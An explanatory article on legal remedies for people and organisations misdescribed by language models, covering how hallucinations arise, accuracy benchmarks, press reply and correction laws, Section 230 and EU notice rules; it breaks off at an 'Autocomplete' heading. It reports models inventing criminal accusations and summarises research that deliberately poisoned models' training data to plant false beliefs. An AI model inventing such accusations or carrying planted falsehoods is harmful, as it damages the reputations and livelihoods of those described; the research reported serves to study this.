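# Remedies for people and organizations misdescribed by language models

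## How a model misdescribes someone, and what a remedy could change

A large language model is a computer program that composes text in reply to a request. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, as does AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results. People use these services to look up job applicants, landlords, suppliers and surgeons. Some answers contain a misdescription, meaning a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or organization. The most serious misdescriptions report crimes, lawsuits or frauds that never took place.

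Most of the remedies available to people or organizations misdescribed by a language model are older than the technology. Newspapers print corrections and replies, search engines remove results, data-protection law lets people demand the correction of inaccurate data about them, and courts award damages for defamation. These remedies were developed for statements that somebody wrote, that stayed in a known place and that many people could read. A model's output (the text it produces in response to one request) often has none of these features, and how far it lacks them depends on how the falsehood arose.

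### Four routes to a false statement

A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next one, given the request and the text so far, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model predicts a large collection of existing text well. This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. Researchers call a fluent but false output a hallucination.

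A model is most likely to invent claims about a subject when its training text contained little about them. Biographies follow a familiar pattern, which the model can fill with probable words even when it has no facts. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a study of reported AI incidents, includes the case of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a child killer.

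A model can also decline to answer, and developers have some control over how often it does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes false answers partly to scoring, because most leaderboards rank models by correct answers and so reward guessing. The company compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model gave nearly as many correct answers and about a third as many false ones.

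Confusion of names is different because the facts are real but belong to someone else. Suppose two dentists in one region are both named Anna Berg, and a disciplinary board has struck one of them off the register. A model has no unique identifier for either woman, and text about both has shaped the same weights, so a question about the dentist who was not disciplined can bring out the other's record. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists "amalgamated hallucinations", outputs that fuse separate facts into one false statement, as a distinct class.

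Many services now use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages or documents when a user asks a question, and the model bases its answer on them. The model can misread these sources. Cossio gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying the regulator rejected it. A similar error about a company could report an acquittal as a conviction and link to a respectable newspaper as the source. Google lost a case that publishers brought in Munich over false AI Overview answers, as Bonk reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (2026).

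Finally, the model may faithfully repeat a false source. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, calls this an "imitative falsehood" when the source was in the training data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) deliberately produced the effect by training models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts inflated the number of people arrested for arson. The trained models said that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the inflated number. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, misleading wording was enough to produce the claim of arrests, even with the number in the training text kept at 24. Correcting a figure in the source may therefore not stop a model from repeating the accusation.

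A model can repeat a false claim from a source it retrieves, even if it was never trained on that source. A BBC podcast host got Google's AI to cite a self-published post, according to Shopifreaks' *Google’s AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026). Publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop models from repeating a falsehood. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims circulating online and received misinformation both before and after publishing its own articles on those claims.

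### No record, no fixed answer, one reader

When a model invents an accusation, there is no stored text to correct, as there is with a newspaper article. The weights contain no sentence about the Norwegian man that an engineer could look up and delete; the model generated the sentence when somebody asked. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on privacy engineering, treats this as a distinct threat to privacy and says that hallucinated personal data "leave no records that could be accessed, rectified, or erased". It adds that developers cannot, in general, selectively untrain data that a model has absorbed into its weights, so errors from false training documents and mixed-up names are hard to remove too. Only retrieval leaves a page that the subject can find. The publisher can change that page if it is false, but has nothing to fix if the page is accurate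 and the model garbled it.

The same question can also bring different answers because the model has no stored sentence to repeat. Most services pick the next word partly at random. In one common method, nucleus sampling, the software keeps just enough of the most probable candidates to cover perhaps 90% of the total probability, then draws one. Always taking the top candidate would make answers repeatable but dull. In a harmless example from *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025), a model asked for the first album of the Irish band Westlife correctly answered *Westlife* one time and wrongly answered *Coast to Coast* another. Answers also vary with the wording and language of the question, the pages that retrieval fetches, and silent updates to the model.

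Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tracked chatbot answers over time. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand on five criteria, including consistency. Many answers were reliable throughout, and there were only a handful of clear failures of consistency. But the questions covered topics such as voter identification and asylum support, which have good public sources that a little-known person's biography lacks.

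When a model repeats a falsehood only some of the time, the subject will have trouble proving either that it occurs or that it has stopped. If the falsehood appears in 2% of answers to a given question, someone who asks once has a 98% chance of missing it, and someone who asks twenty times has only about a one in three chance of seeing it. Yet if 10,000 people ask, about 200 of them will read it. A company that tests the question a few times and reports the problem solved may be sincere but mistaken.

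Each of those 200 readers also gets a private answer. The person or organization described is usually not among them and may learn of the statement by accident, or when a contract falls through. An AI Overview is more public, since many people type the same search, but it too can change from one search to the next.

### How often it happens

The published tests mostly cover public figures, general knowledge and the news. One of them, PersonQA, is a set of questions about public figures that OpenAI used in its safety documents. Techzine reported that GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 19% on it in February 2025. OpenAI's later o3 model made more claims overall, and so made more correct claims and more false ones.

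A second measure, FActScore, splits a generated biography into single claims and checks each one. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results for seven models without web access, which got between 3.7% and 37.7% of claims wrong. It also published results for five models with web access, which got between 1.0% and 5.7% wrong. Retrieval evidently helps a great deal, at least for people who have a decent page about them online. But a whole biography is more likely to contain an error than a single claim is. If errors are independent, a biography of twenty claims has an 18% chance of at least one error at a 1% error rate, and a 64% chance at a 5% rate.

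Newer models make fewer factual errors. In August 2026 OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations heavy in factual questions, on conversations in which users had flagged errors, and on hard medical, legal and financial requests. A second model searched the web for mistakes in the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the result is better evidence that models are improving than of how often they make errors in everyday use.

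OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures how often a model repeats the specific error that a user had reported. GPT-6 Astra did so significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the test compares one model with its successor and does not track what happened to any individual complaint.

Models vary widely in general knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs independent benchmarks, gives its highest accuracy score, 79%, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The firm also reports each model's hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right. Declining to answer lowers this rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8%, which suggests that a low rate depends less on knowledge than on declining when in doubt. Declining when in doubt is also more useful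 than knowledge to someone whom a model might falsely accuse of a crime.

The best figures on the accuracy of AI Overviews come from the start-up Oumi, which ran 4,326 Google searches for the *New York Times* using questions from SimpleQA. The Decoder reported in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* that the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to its Gemini 3 model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not support rose from 37% to 56%. According to The Decoder, Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes".

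Popular Science multiplied the error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of questionable answers an hour. Not every search brings up an overview or resembles a SimpleQA question, so the estimate is unreliable. Even a small fraction of that total would be a very large number of false statements, some of them about people and firms.

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published a study in which journalists from 22 broadcasters rated AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%.

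By August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, were getting better results on a narrower task. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, such as why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A model can retrieve what reporters and fact-checkers have written about such stories, but a rumour about a plumber doesn't attract that coverage.

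The test closest to the plumber's situation comes from the developers of Apertus, a family of open models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports attempts to get the models to describe a nonexistent lawsuit against a private person, using a two-stage prompt, and to write biographies that identify a real person but get the life wrong. The models rejected the lawsuit almost every time, except in the one tested language with little training text. Overall, results varied strongly with the language and the name. None of these tests measures how often models produce damaging falsehoods about private individuals or small companies, so the number of people and companies affected is unknown.

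### What a remedy can aim at

A person or firm misdescribed by a model may want several remedies, and a procedure that provides one may not help with the others.

- Stopping repetition. Because answers vary, success here means that the falsehood becomes rare across phrasings, languages and later versions of the model. A company can try to alter the model or put a filter on its outputs. Cossio recounts a mathematical proof that every computable model must err on some questions, but this only rules out a promise of no errors at all. It does not prevent a company from suppressing one sentence about one man.
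- Telling past readers. A newspaper's correction reaches roughly the public that saw the mistake. With a chatbot, only the operator could know who received the false answer. OpenAI evaluates its models on old conversations that users had flagged, so it evidently keeps some, though it strips out the users' identities for that purpose.
- Adding the subject's side. A reply needs a place beside the statement it answers, and a text composed afresh for each reader has no fixed margin. The subject can publish a reply on the web and hope that retrieval picks it up.
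- Compensation. Money can make good a lost job or contract, provided that the claimant can show who read the statement and what followed. American defamation law also asks about the defendant's state of mind, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a model's maker should be liable where a defective design led to the publication.
- Deterrence. Liability of that kind would reach beyond the individual claimant, since it would give every developer a reason to build models that decline more and invent less.

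The first of these aims is hard to check. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu planted false capital cities in eight models. When asked directly, the models gave the planted answer at least 95.8% of the time. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, they made choices that matched the planted answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models with truthful training did. A model's answers about a person are therefore a poor guide to how it will treat that person in a task such as sorting job applications.

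There is even less evidence on which responses work. Popchanovska and colleagues sorted the reported responses to 6,893 entries in three databases of AI incidents. Their categories include corrections, restrictions, lawsuits, payments, avoidance and denial. These categories describe what companies and others reportedly did but don't show whether it reduced the harm.

The remedies available depend on who is complaining as well as on what they want. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, like most data protection laws, protects information about living people. A person whom a chatbot calls a fraudster can invoke a right to have inaccurate data corrected, without proving financial loss or going to court first. A limited company generally has no such right, so it has to rely on defamation or unfair-competition law, or on whatever complaint form the AI company offers. If the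 false statement also identifies one of the company's directors or staff, that person can complain in their own name.

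## Before the web: replies, corrections and retractions in the press

A company with no claim under data-protection law can still use most of the remedies that legislators and editors developed for newspapers and broadcasters. A right of reply lets the subject write an answer that the newspaper or station must carry. Press codes require the publication to print a correction written by the publisher. Under American retraction statutes, a publisher who withdraws a false statement in time owes less in damages if the subject sues.

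### The right of reply

France's much-amended *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse* (2018) lets anyone whom a French newspaper names or otherwise identifies demand space for a reply. They need not show that the article was wrong. The French government explained in an answer to the Assemblée nationale that the right is meant to let people put their own view to readers.

The publication director, who is legally answerable for the paper's contents, must print the reply. A daily must do so within three days of receiving it. The reply appears in the same place and the same type as the article, free of charge and without interruptions. It can be as long as the article, up to 200 lines, and can run to 50 lines even if the article was shorter. A director who refuses risks a fine of €3,750, and the subject can ask a court to order publication. The court must rule within ten days. The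 subject must sue within three months of publication, a limit that the Cour de cassation (2023), the country's highest civil court, has upheld. People whom a paper named in connection with a prosecution get another three months once an acquittal or dismissal is final.

A 2004 law extended the scheme to websites and kept the three-day deadline. The right of reply is strictly personal, according to the Cour d'appel de Montpellier in *Droit de réponse* (2012). In online cases, a decree (France, 2007) lets the subject offer to drop the reply if the publisher deletes or corrects the passage. A publisher who does so within three days need not carry the reply.

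Germany leaves press law to its states, which provide for a *Gegendarstellung*, or counter-statement. Under Brandenburg's 1993 press law, any person or body affected by a factual claim in a periodical may demand one. The right does not cover opinions, and the reply must also keep to facts. It must reach the publisher without delay and within three months of publication. The publisher must print it in the next issue not yet closed for printing, in the same part of the paper and the same type, and may not print it as a reader's letter. Editors may comment on the reply in the same issue only if they keep to facts, and breaking that rule can cost up to €25,000.

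The German claimant does not have to prove the report false either. If the publisher refuses to print the reply, a court can order it to do so under the rules for interim injunctions, without evidence of urgency and with no full trial afterwards. Judges reject replies that are plainly untrue or serve no legitimate interest. Bavaria's *Art. 10 Gegendarstellung* names criminal content as the only ground for refusal, but the state's appeal court still rejected a claim in *Fehlendes berechtigtes Interesse für Gegendarstellungsanspruch* (OLG München, 2024). The claimant had objected to the introduction of an article whose main text already corrected the impression it gave. Publishers can contest an order for years. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2018), Germany's constitutional court, turned down a news magazine's complaint about a reply to an article from February 2013.

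In Germany, a published reply has to make sense on its own, so it repeats the accusation. A Munich court held in *Begründeter Gegendarstellungsanspruch* (LG München I, 2023) that readers must be able to compare the claim with the answer without finding the old issue. HHU's *Volksinitiative ´Keine Geschenke den Hohenzollern´* summarizes a 2019 case from the web, in which a Berlin court ordered a branch of the Left party to publish a reply about the former royal family's demands for a museum. The reply began by quoting what the party had claimed "at this place", under a given headline.

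International rules generally grant a right of reply only when the original statement was inaccurate. Article 28 of the European Union's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010) requires a right of reply "or equivalent remedies" for people and companies when a television programme damages their reputation or other legitimate interests by asserting incorrect facts. The broadcaster must transmit the reply within a reasonable time and in a manner suited to the original programme, and courts must be able to review disputes. Member states set the deadlines and procedure.

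The Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2004)16 on the right of reply in the new media environment* (2004) extends the idea to online news. It is not binding, but it comes closest to describing how a reply might work on a screen. The reply should have the same prominence as the contested statement, so that it reaches the same public with the same impact. If the original stays in an electronic archive, a link should connect the two. States should decide how long media must keep copies, and a tribunal or similar body should be able to order publication. Britain and Slovakia reserved the right not to comply for online services. EDRi, a European digital-rights group, reported the objection that a human rights organization might have to give space on its website to a dictatorship's spokesman in a dispute over facts nobody could verify.

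Article 14 of the American Convention on Human Rights gives a right of reply or correction to anyone injured by "inaccurate or offensive statements" that a legally regulated medium has disseminated to the general public. The injured person may use the same outlet, under conditions that national law sets. Costa Rica asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights whether a state with no such law had any obligation to its people. In *Enforceability of the Right to Reply or Correction* (1986), the court answered unanimously that the right is enforceable internationally and that a state without the necessary rules must adopt them.

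Brazil's Law 13,188 of 2015 sets out a detailed right of reply. It protects people and companies whose honour, reputation, name or brand a media outlet has attacked, even by honest mistake, and it applies on any platform. It does not cover readers' comments on an outlet's website. The subject has 60 days from each publication to write to the outlet. If no reply appears within seven days, the subject can go to court, where the judge should decide within 30 days of the filing. The reply must match the original in prominence and size. Unlike in the French exchange, the subject keeps the right to reply even if the outlet volunteers a correction.

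### Corrections under a press code

Britain has no general right of reply to newspapers. Most national papers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a regulator that publishers fund and join by contract, though the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* have not joined. IPSO enforces the Editors' Code of Practice, whose first clause requires papers to take care over accuracy and to correct a significant inaccuracy promptly and with "due prominence". They must also give a fair opportunity to reply when someone reasonably calls for it.

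People and companies can complain to IPSO within four months of publication, or within twelve if the article is still online. The publisher first gets a chance to settle the complaint. If that fails, IPSO's committee considers only whether the article was significantly inaccurate or misleading. If it upholds the complaint, it can require the publisher to publish a correction or the committee's ruling, and it decides where the text appears. The procedure does not provide damages.

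Due prominence depends on how the error reached the reader. In March 2016 the *Sun* ran the front-page headline "Queen backs Brexit", and Buckingham Palace complained to IPSO, which found that the article did not support the headline. IPSO required the paper to print the ruling on page two, with a front-page notice directing readers to it.

### Retraction in American law

More than thirty American states have retraction statutes, and the details vary considerably. California's applies to daily and weekly news publications and to broadcasters. The subject must demand a correction within 20 days of learning of the statement, and the publisher then has three weeks to print or broadcast one about as conspicuously as the original. If the subject makes no demand, or the publisher complies, the subject can recover only specific financial losses. Florida requires written notice at least five days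 before a suit against the media. In Georgia, a timely retraction rules out punitive damages. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI there without having requested a retraction, and this counted against him.

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model legislation for the states, tried to standardize state law on corrections with the Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act of 1993. Only North Dakota, Texas and Washington have adopted it, with changes. The uniform text covers writings, broadcasts, speech and electronic transmissions, whether or not they come from the press.

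Under the act, the subject of a statement must ask for a correction before suing for defamation, unless the publisher has already made one. The request must be in writing, identify the false statement and say, as far as the subject knows, when and where it appeared. A subject who doesn't ask within 90 days of learning of the statement can recover only provable economic loss. The publisher may ask for evidence that the statement is false, and a subject who unreasonably withholds it faces the same limit. A publisher who prints a sufficient correction within 45 days of the request is also liable only for provable economic loss. If the publisher refuses, the subject can bring an ordinary defamation suit, under the usual burden of proof.

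To be sufficient, a correction must be likely to reach substantially the same audience as the original. A later issue or broadcast of the same publication normally qualifies. If there won't be one and the parties cannot agree on a substitute, the act provides for the correction to run in the newspaper with the largest circulation in the region.

None of these statutes compels anyone to print anything. A publisher can always refuse and take its chances in court.

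### *Red Lion* and *Tornillo*

Two Supreme Court decisions, five years apart, leave American legislators little freedom to go further. The first concerned a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. In 1964 it carried a talk by the preacher Billy James Hargis attacking Fred Cook, who had written a critical book about the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and that Cook had worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, ordered it to give him the time.

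The Supreme Court upheld that order without dissent in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). The justices reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to license some and exclude the rest. A station therefore held its frequency partly on behalf of everyone who could not have one, and the public's interest in hearing different voices came before the station's interest in controlling its airtime.

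In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court refused to apply anything similar to print. Under a 1913 Florida law, a newspaper that attacked a candidate's character or record had to print the candidate's reply on request, free of charge, as conspicuously as the attack and in the same type. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, demanded space after two hostile editorials, and the *Herald* turned him down. The Court unanimously struck down the law. Chief Justice Burger wrote of press responsibility that "like many other virtues it cannot be legislated". The Court reasoned that a compulsory reply costs money and takes space from other material, so cautious editors might stop criticizing candidates. It added that the law would fail even if a reply cost nothing, because deciding what goes into a newspaper is the editors' job.

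In a short concurrence, Justice Brennan wrote that he understood the decision to leave open whether a state may order a retraction for a plaintiff who has proved a statement false and defamatory. *Red Lion* has lost most of its practical effect, because the commission dropped its general fairness rule in 1987 and a federal appeals court ended the rule on personal attacks in 2000.

### Who would have to carry the reply

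The European and Latin American reply laws are written for media with someone in charge of the contents. The European Union defines an audiovisual media service as one in which a provider offers programmes to the general public under its "editorial responsibility". The Council of Europe's 2004 text covers the "periodic dissemination to the public of edited information". Brazil's law covers reports, notes and news items. A chatbot has no editor who reads an answer before the user does, and it doesn't publish in periodic issues, so on an ordinary reading these definitions exclude it.

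In 2011 the Council of Europe urged governments to adopt a new, broader notion of media that includes everyone who produces and disseminates content to potentially large numbers of people. An AI company would fit that description, but the definition also includes editorial control or oversight. One could argue that training and output filters (checks outside the model that block or change certain answers) amount to oversight, but that argument is weak when no employee has ever seen the sentence in question.

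Courts have found it easier to hold a company liable for a statement. Moody (2026) reports in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that the Munich judges who ruled against Google treated AI Overviews as the company's own content. Tedone (2026) writes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that in England, who publishes an AI-generated statement is still among the hardest questions in the field. But a company can be liable for its words without being a periodical, and the publishers who sued in Munich won an injunction against repetition rather than a counter-statement.

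### Deadlines and evidence

The subject of a newspaper article can usually find out about it within days. Someone described in a private chat may learn of it a year later, long after the French and German time limits have expired. The Swiss rule, according to myright.ch, gives the subject 20 days from learning of the statement, but no more than three months from its dissemination. A legislator could fix these limits with one sentence. Brazil's 60-day limit adapts better. If each output counts as a new publication, the period restarts whenever the model repeats the falsehood, so missing an earlier answer doesn't harm the subject's claim.

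Evidence is harder to obtain when the statement comes from a chatbot. Under Bavarian law, a reply must identify the passages it disputes, but the subject of a chatbot's answer has at best a screenshot from whoever asked the question. If someone asks again, the answer may word the accusation differently or leave it out. The Council of Europe's solution was for media to keep copies of what they had published. Applying this to chatbots would require companies to store millions of people's private conversations so that the few people who complain would have evidence.

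### A reply without a page

One advantage of a chatbot over a newspaper is that it can show a reply repeatedly. A newspaper prints a reply once, and readers who miss that issue never see it. Chatbot software can detect a name in a question and add a link or a few lines to the answer each time, for as long as the dispute lasts.

By 2007 the law professor Frank Pasquale had suggested something similar for search engines. In *Asterisk Revisited*, he imagined a man whose name brings up only negative opinions and mistaken accusations, and asked whether the man should be able to place an asterisk on the results page linking to his side of the story. The case for such a link is arguably stronger now. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), AI services give one synthesized answer, while search engines give a list of links. Someone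 reading the list might at least find a second opinion.

However, a reply that appears whenever a person is named could spread an invented accusation. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 people who ask about a man read the falsehood. If his reply accompanies every answer and repeats what it denies, as German replies do, the other 9,800 will learn of the accusation from his reply. Because people share names, a reply from the dentist whom the disciplinary board struck off would also appear beside answers about her blameless namesake.

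To show the reply only when an answer contains the accusation, the company would need a second program that could recognize the accusation in any wording, and it could use that program to withhold the accusation instead. For claims the model invented, the French option of giving up a reply in return for prompt deletion or correction therefore makes more sense than a reply. A reply is more useful when the system has retrieved a real article whose account the subject disputes, because the claim is then fairly stable, it has an identifiable source, and readers gain something from hearing both sides.

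Proposals to attach replies to model answers also have to specify how long a reply may be. A fifty-line reply to a one-line remark would be tolerable in a newspaper column, but on a phone it would make the answer hard to find, and a voice assistant would take several minutes to read it aloud.

### Replies without proof of falsity

The French and German laws work quickly because nobody has to establish the truth first. The same approach would suit AI companies, since they have no reporters to send out and often no source to check. It would also let people attach their own account to accurate statements about themselves.

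Grimmelmann (2007), in *Don't Censor Search*, objected to Pasquale's asterisk. He asked whether George W. Bush could put one on every progressive blog, and predicted that spammers would consider changing their names to "Cheap Mortgage" to get onto a popular results page. He also thought that one compulsory form of annotation might keep search engines from developing better ones. Still, he preferred Pasquale's idea to removing results, because it answers speech with more speech.

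His worry about numbers is more serious for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because a newspaper owes replies only to the people it has written about, while a model will write about almost anybody. The German conditions (facts only, a signature, a legitimate interest) would keep out some of the advertising but would do less to stop a fraudster with a well-drafted denial.

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) rejects "notice-and-response regimes" for chatbots altogether. It argues that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can deal with most harmful content, and that such regimes would damage competition and innovation. The argument has some merit for invented claims, because a second chatbot will often not produce the same made-up criminal conviction. But it relies on readers who check. An employer with forty applicants may move on to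 the next one without telling the rejected applicant why.

### Corrections and retractions for past readers

Under press codes, a publisher should correct the text and tell its readers. When a model makes up an accusation, the AI company has no text to correct. It may, however, be better able than a newspaper to reach the people who saw the accusation, because newspapers don't know who read a particular article. A chatbot operator that keeps conversation histories could search them for the false statement and place a correction in the same conversations. This wouldn't reach readers who had deleted their history or used the model through another company's product, and searching private chats would intrude on users' privacy. Even so, a notice to, say, 200 people who saw the statement would come closer to due prominence than a correction on an obscure page of the company's website.

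Under the uniform act, such a notice would meet the requirement of reaching the same audience, but the act's fallback, an advertisement in the region's largest newspaper, would announce to half a million people an accusation that only a handful had read. Tedone notes that English claimants, who must show serious harm to their reputation, may find that hard if only a few users saw the output, particularly if those users recognized that it might be wrong.

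Of these remedies, the request for a correction is the easiest to apply to language models. It takes only a written message that identifies the statement and says that it is false, and it doesn't depend on an edition, a page or an audience. Where a statute covers only news media, as California's does, an AI company probably cannot claim the reduction in damages, and the subject need not request a correction before suing. Requesting one is still sensible. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that under existing common law a company becomes liable if it learns of a defamatory output, has an opportunity to correct it and continues to publish it. The press statutes never had to define what correcting a statement requires of a company whose model may generate the same claim again in other words.

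### Could an American legislature order replies from chatbots?

*Red Lion* offers little support for such a law because it rested on a shortage of broadcast frequencies, whereas a reader who distrusts one chatbot can open another. Only a few companies run the strongest models, but Tornillo's side made a similar argument about concentrated newspaper ownership, and it did not persuade the Court.

*Tornillo* is harder to apply. A link under an answer costs almost nothing and displaces no other article, so the Court's concern about space mostly doesn't apply. Its concern for editorial judgment still does if a model's output is somebody's speech. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* argues that it is, because the expressive input comes from humans throughout, and that courts should therefore be wary of compelled viewpoints. In 2024 the Supreme Court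 relied on *Tornillo* when it treated social networks' curation of their main feeds as expression, but it did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do. In May 2025, early in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

Tushnet (2013), in notes on a conference about search engines and platforms, recorded the view that a right of reply has "some force" under the First Amendment if Google says that it isn't speaking. An AI company must also choose whether to claim its answers as its own speech. If it tells one court that they are its protected speech, it will struggle to tell another that nobody at the company made the statement, but if it disowns them, it gives up its best argument against carrying a reply. An order to correct a statement that a court has already found false and defamatory would avoid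 part of this difficulty, because it falls within the question that Brennan left open.

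## 1996 to 2022: search engines, notices and the removal of results

A newspaper publisher chooses what to print, so legislators could make it responsible for replies and corrections. Online services are harder to regulate this way because they carry huge amounts of text that nobody at the company has read. Hofmann (2026) describes such intermediaries as businesses that pass on a third party's violation rather than committing one directly.

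In the United States, most online services have no legal duty to the subject of a false statement, even after a complaint. In Europe, they can be liable if they leave unlawful material up after receiving a notice about it. An American law older than the web requires credit-reporting agencies to investigate complaints and delete whatever they cannot verify.

### Section 230 and *Zeran*

Under American defamation law, a newspaper that prints a reader's letter counts as a publisher and is as liable for it as the reader. A bookseller counts as a distributor and is liable only if it knows about the defamatory statement. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor. Four years later a state court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, because Prodigy advertised that it controlled content and screened messages. Prodigy would have been safer from liability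 if it had screened nothing. Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage whose two leaders pleaded guilty to fraud in 1999, had sued Prodigy after an anonymous user accused the firm of fraud.

Congress reversed the Prodigy decision in 1996 with Section 230, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its central sentence bars treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, and since 2023 lawyers have argued over whether that definition covers AI companies. A second clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The immunity does not extend to intellectual property, and people later used this exception to hide true statements.

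The case of Kenneth Zeran, who ran a business from his home in Seattle, showed how far the immunity went. In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, somebody posted a message on an AOL bulletin board advertising T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The message told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's number. AOL promised to remove it but told him its policy was not to post retractions. More messages followed, and by the end of the month Zeran was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. Then a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read the first message on air and urged listeners to call. The calls fell to fifteen a day only after a local newspaper exposed the hoax and the station apologized.

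Zeran argued that once he had told AOL about the hoax, it had to delete the messages promptly, tell its subscribers they were false and screen out new ones. Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected every point in *Zeran v. America Online*, reasoning that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the immunity covers both, with or without notice. He also thought liability after notice would work badly. Each complaint would require a quick investigation and a legal judgment. A service would risk a lawsuit by keeping a message but not by deleting it, so it would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about. Services that looked for harmful messages would only gain more knowledge that plaintiffs could use against them. Anyone who disliked another person's speech would also have "a no-cost means to create the basis for future lawsuits".

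By December 2017, every federal appeals court to consider the *Zeran* rule had applied it, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy* (2017). Zittrain (2018), in *Zeran v. AOL essay*, contrasts this with the *New York Times*, which could still face a suit over a defamatory letter to the editor. The subject of an online falsehood can sue its author, but the author is often anonymous or has no money. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that Yelp did not have to obey an order to delete a review that a trial court had found defamatory.

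### Liability after notice in Europe

Under Article 14 of the European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that stores material for its users is not liable for it as long as it does not know that the material is illegal. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access. Article 15 forbids member states from requiring such companies to monitor everything they store.

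The directive did not specify what a notice had to contain or how companies should handle false ones. In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom uploaded an 1871 text by the writer Multatuli to ten hosting companies. It then complained to them from a free email account, posing as an invented copyright society. The text had been out of copyright for decades, but seven of the companies took it down. The test was small, but the companies behaved as Wilkinson had predicted.

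The Digital Services Act of 2022 keeps the basic rule in Article 6 and adds rules for notices. Article 16 requires hosting companies to accept notices electronically from anyone. A notice should explain why the material is illegal, give the material's exact web address, identify the sender and state that the sender believes the notice is accurate and complete. It gives the company knowledge of illegal material only if a careful company could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The company must confirm receipt, reach a decision that is not arbitrary and tell the sender the result. If it restricts a user's material, it must also give that user its reasons.

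Articles 20 and 21 add two stages of appeal, but only against online platforms, which are hosts that spread users' material to the public. Small firms are exempt. Both the person who complained and the person who posted the material have at least six months to contest a decision with the platform free of charge. The platform may not leave that review entirely to software. Either side can then go to a certified dispute-settlement body, which normally decides within 90 days, but its decision is not binding. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones.

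The person or organization described can also go to court. LG München I (2026), which ruled against Google over AI Overviews, pointed out that Article 6 leaves national courts free to order a company to end or prevent a violation, as the directive had done before.

A complaint about a chatbot does not fit this form well. The answer usually has no web address, so the sender would have to give the question, the date and the wording. The act also defines hosting as storing information that a user provided, but the company's own system writes a chatbot's answers. The requirements to acknowledge a complaint, decide it, give reasons and hear an appeal would work as well for an AI company as for a platform, because they do not depend on where the statement came from.

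### Autocomplete

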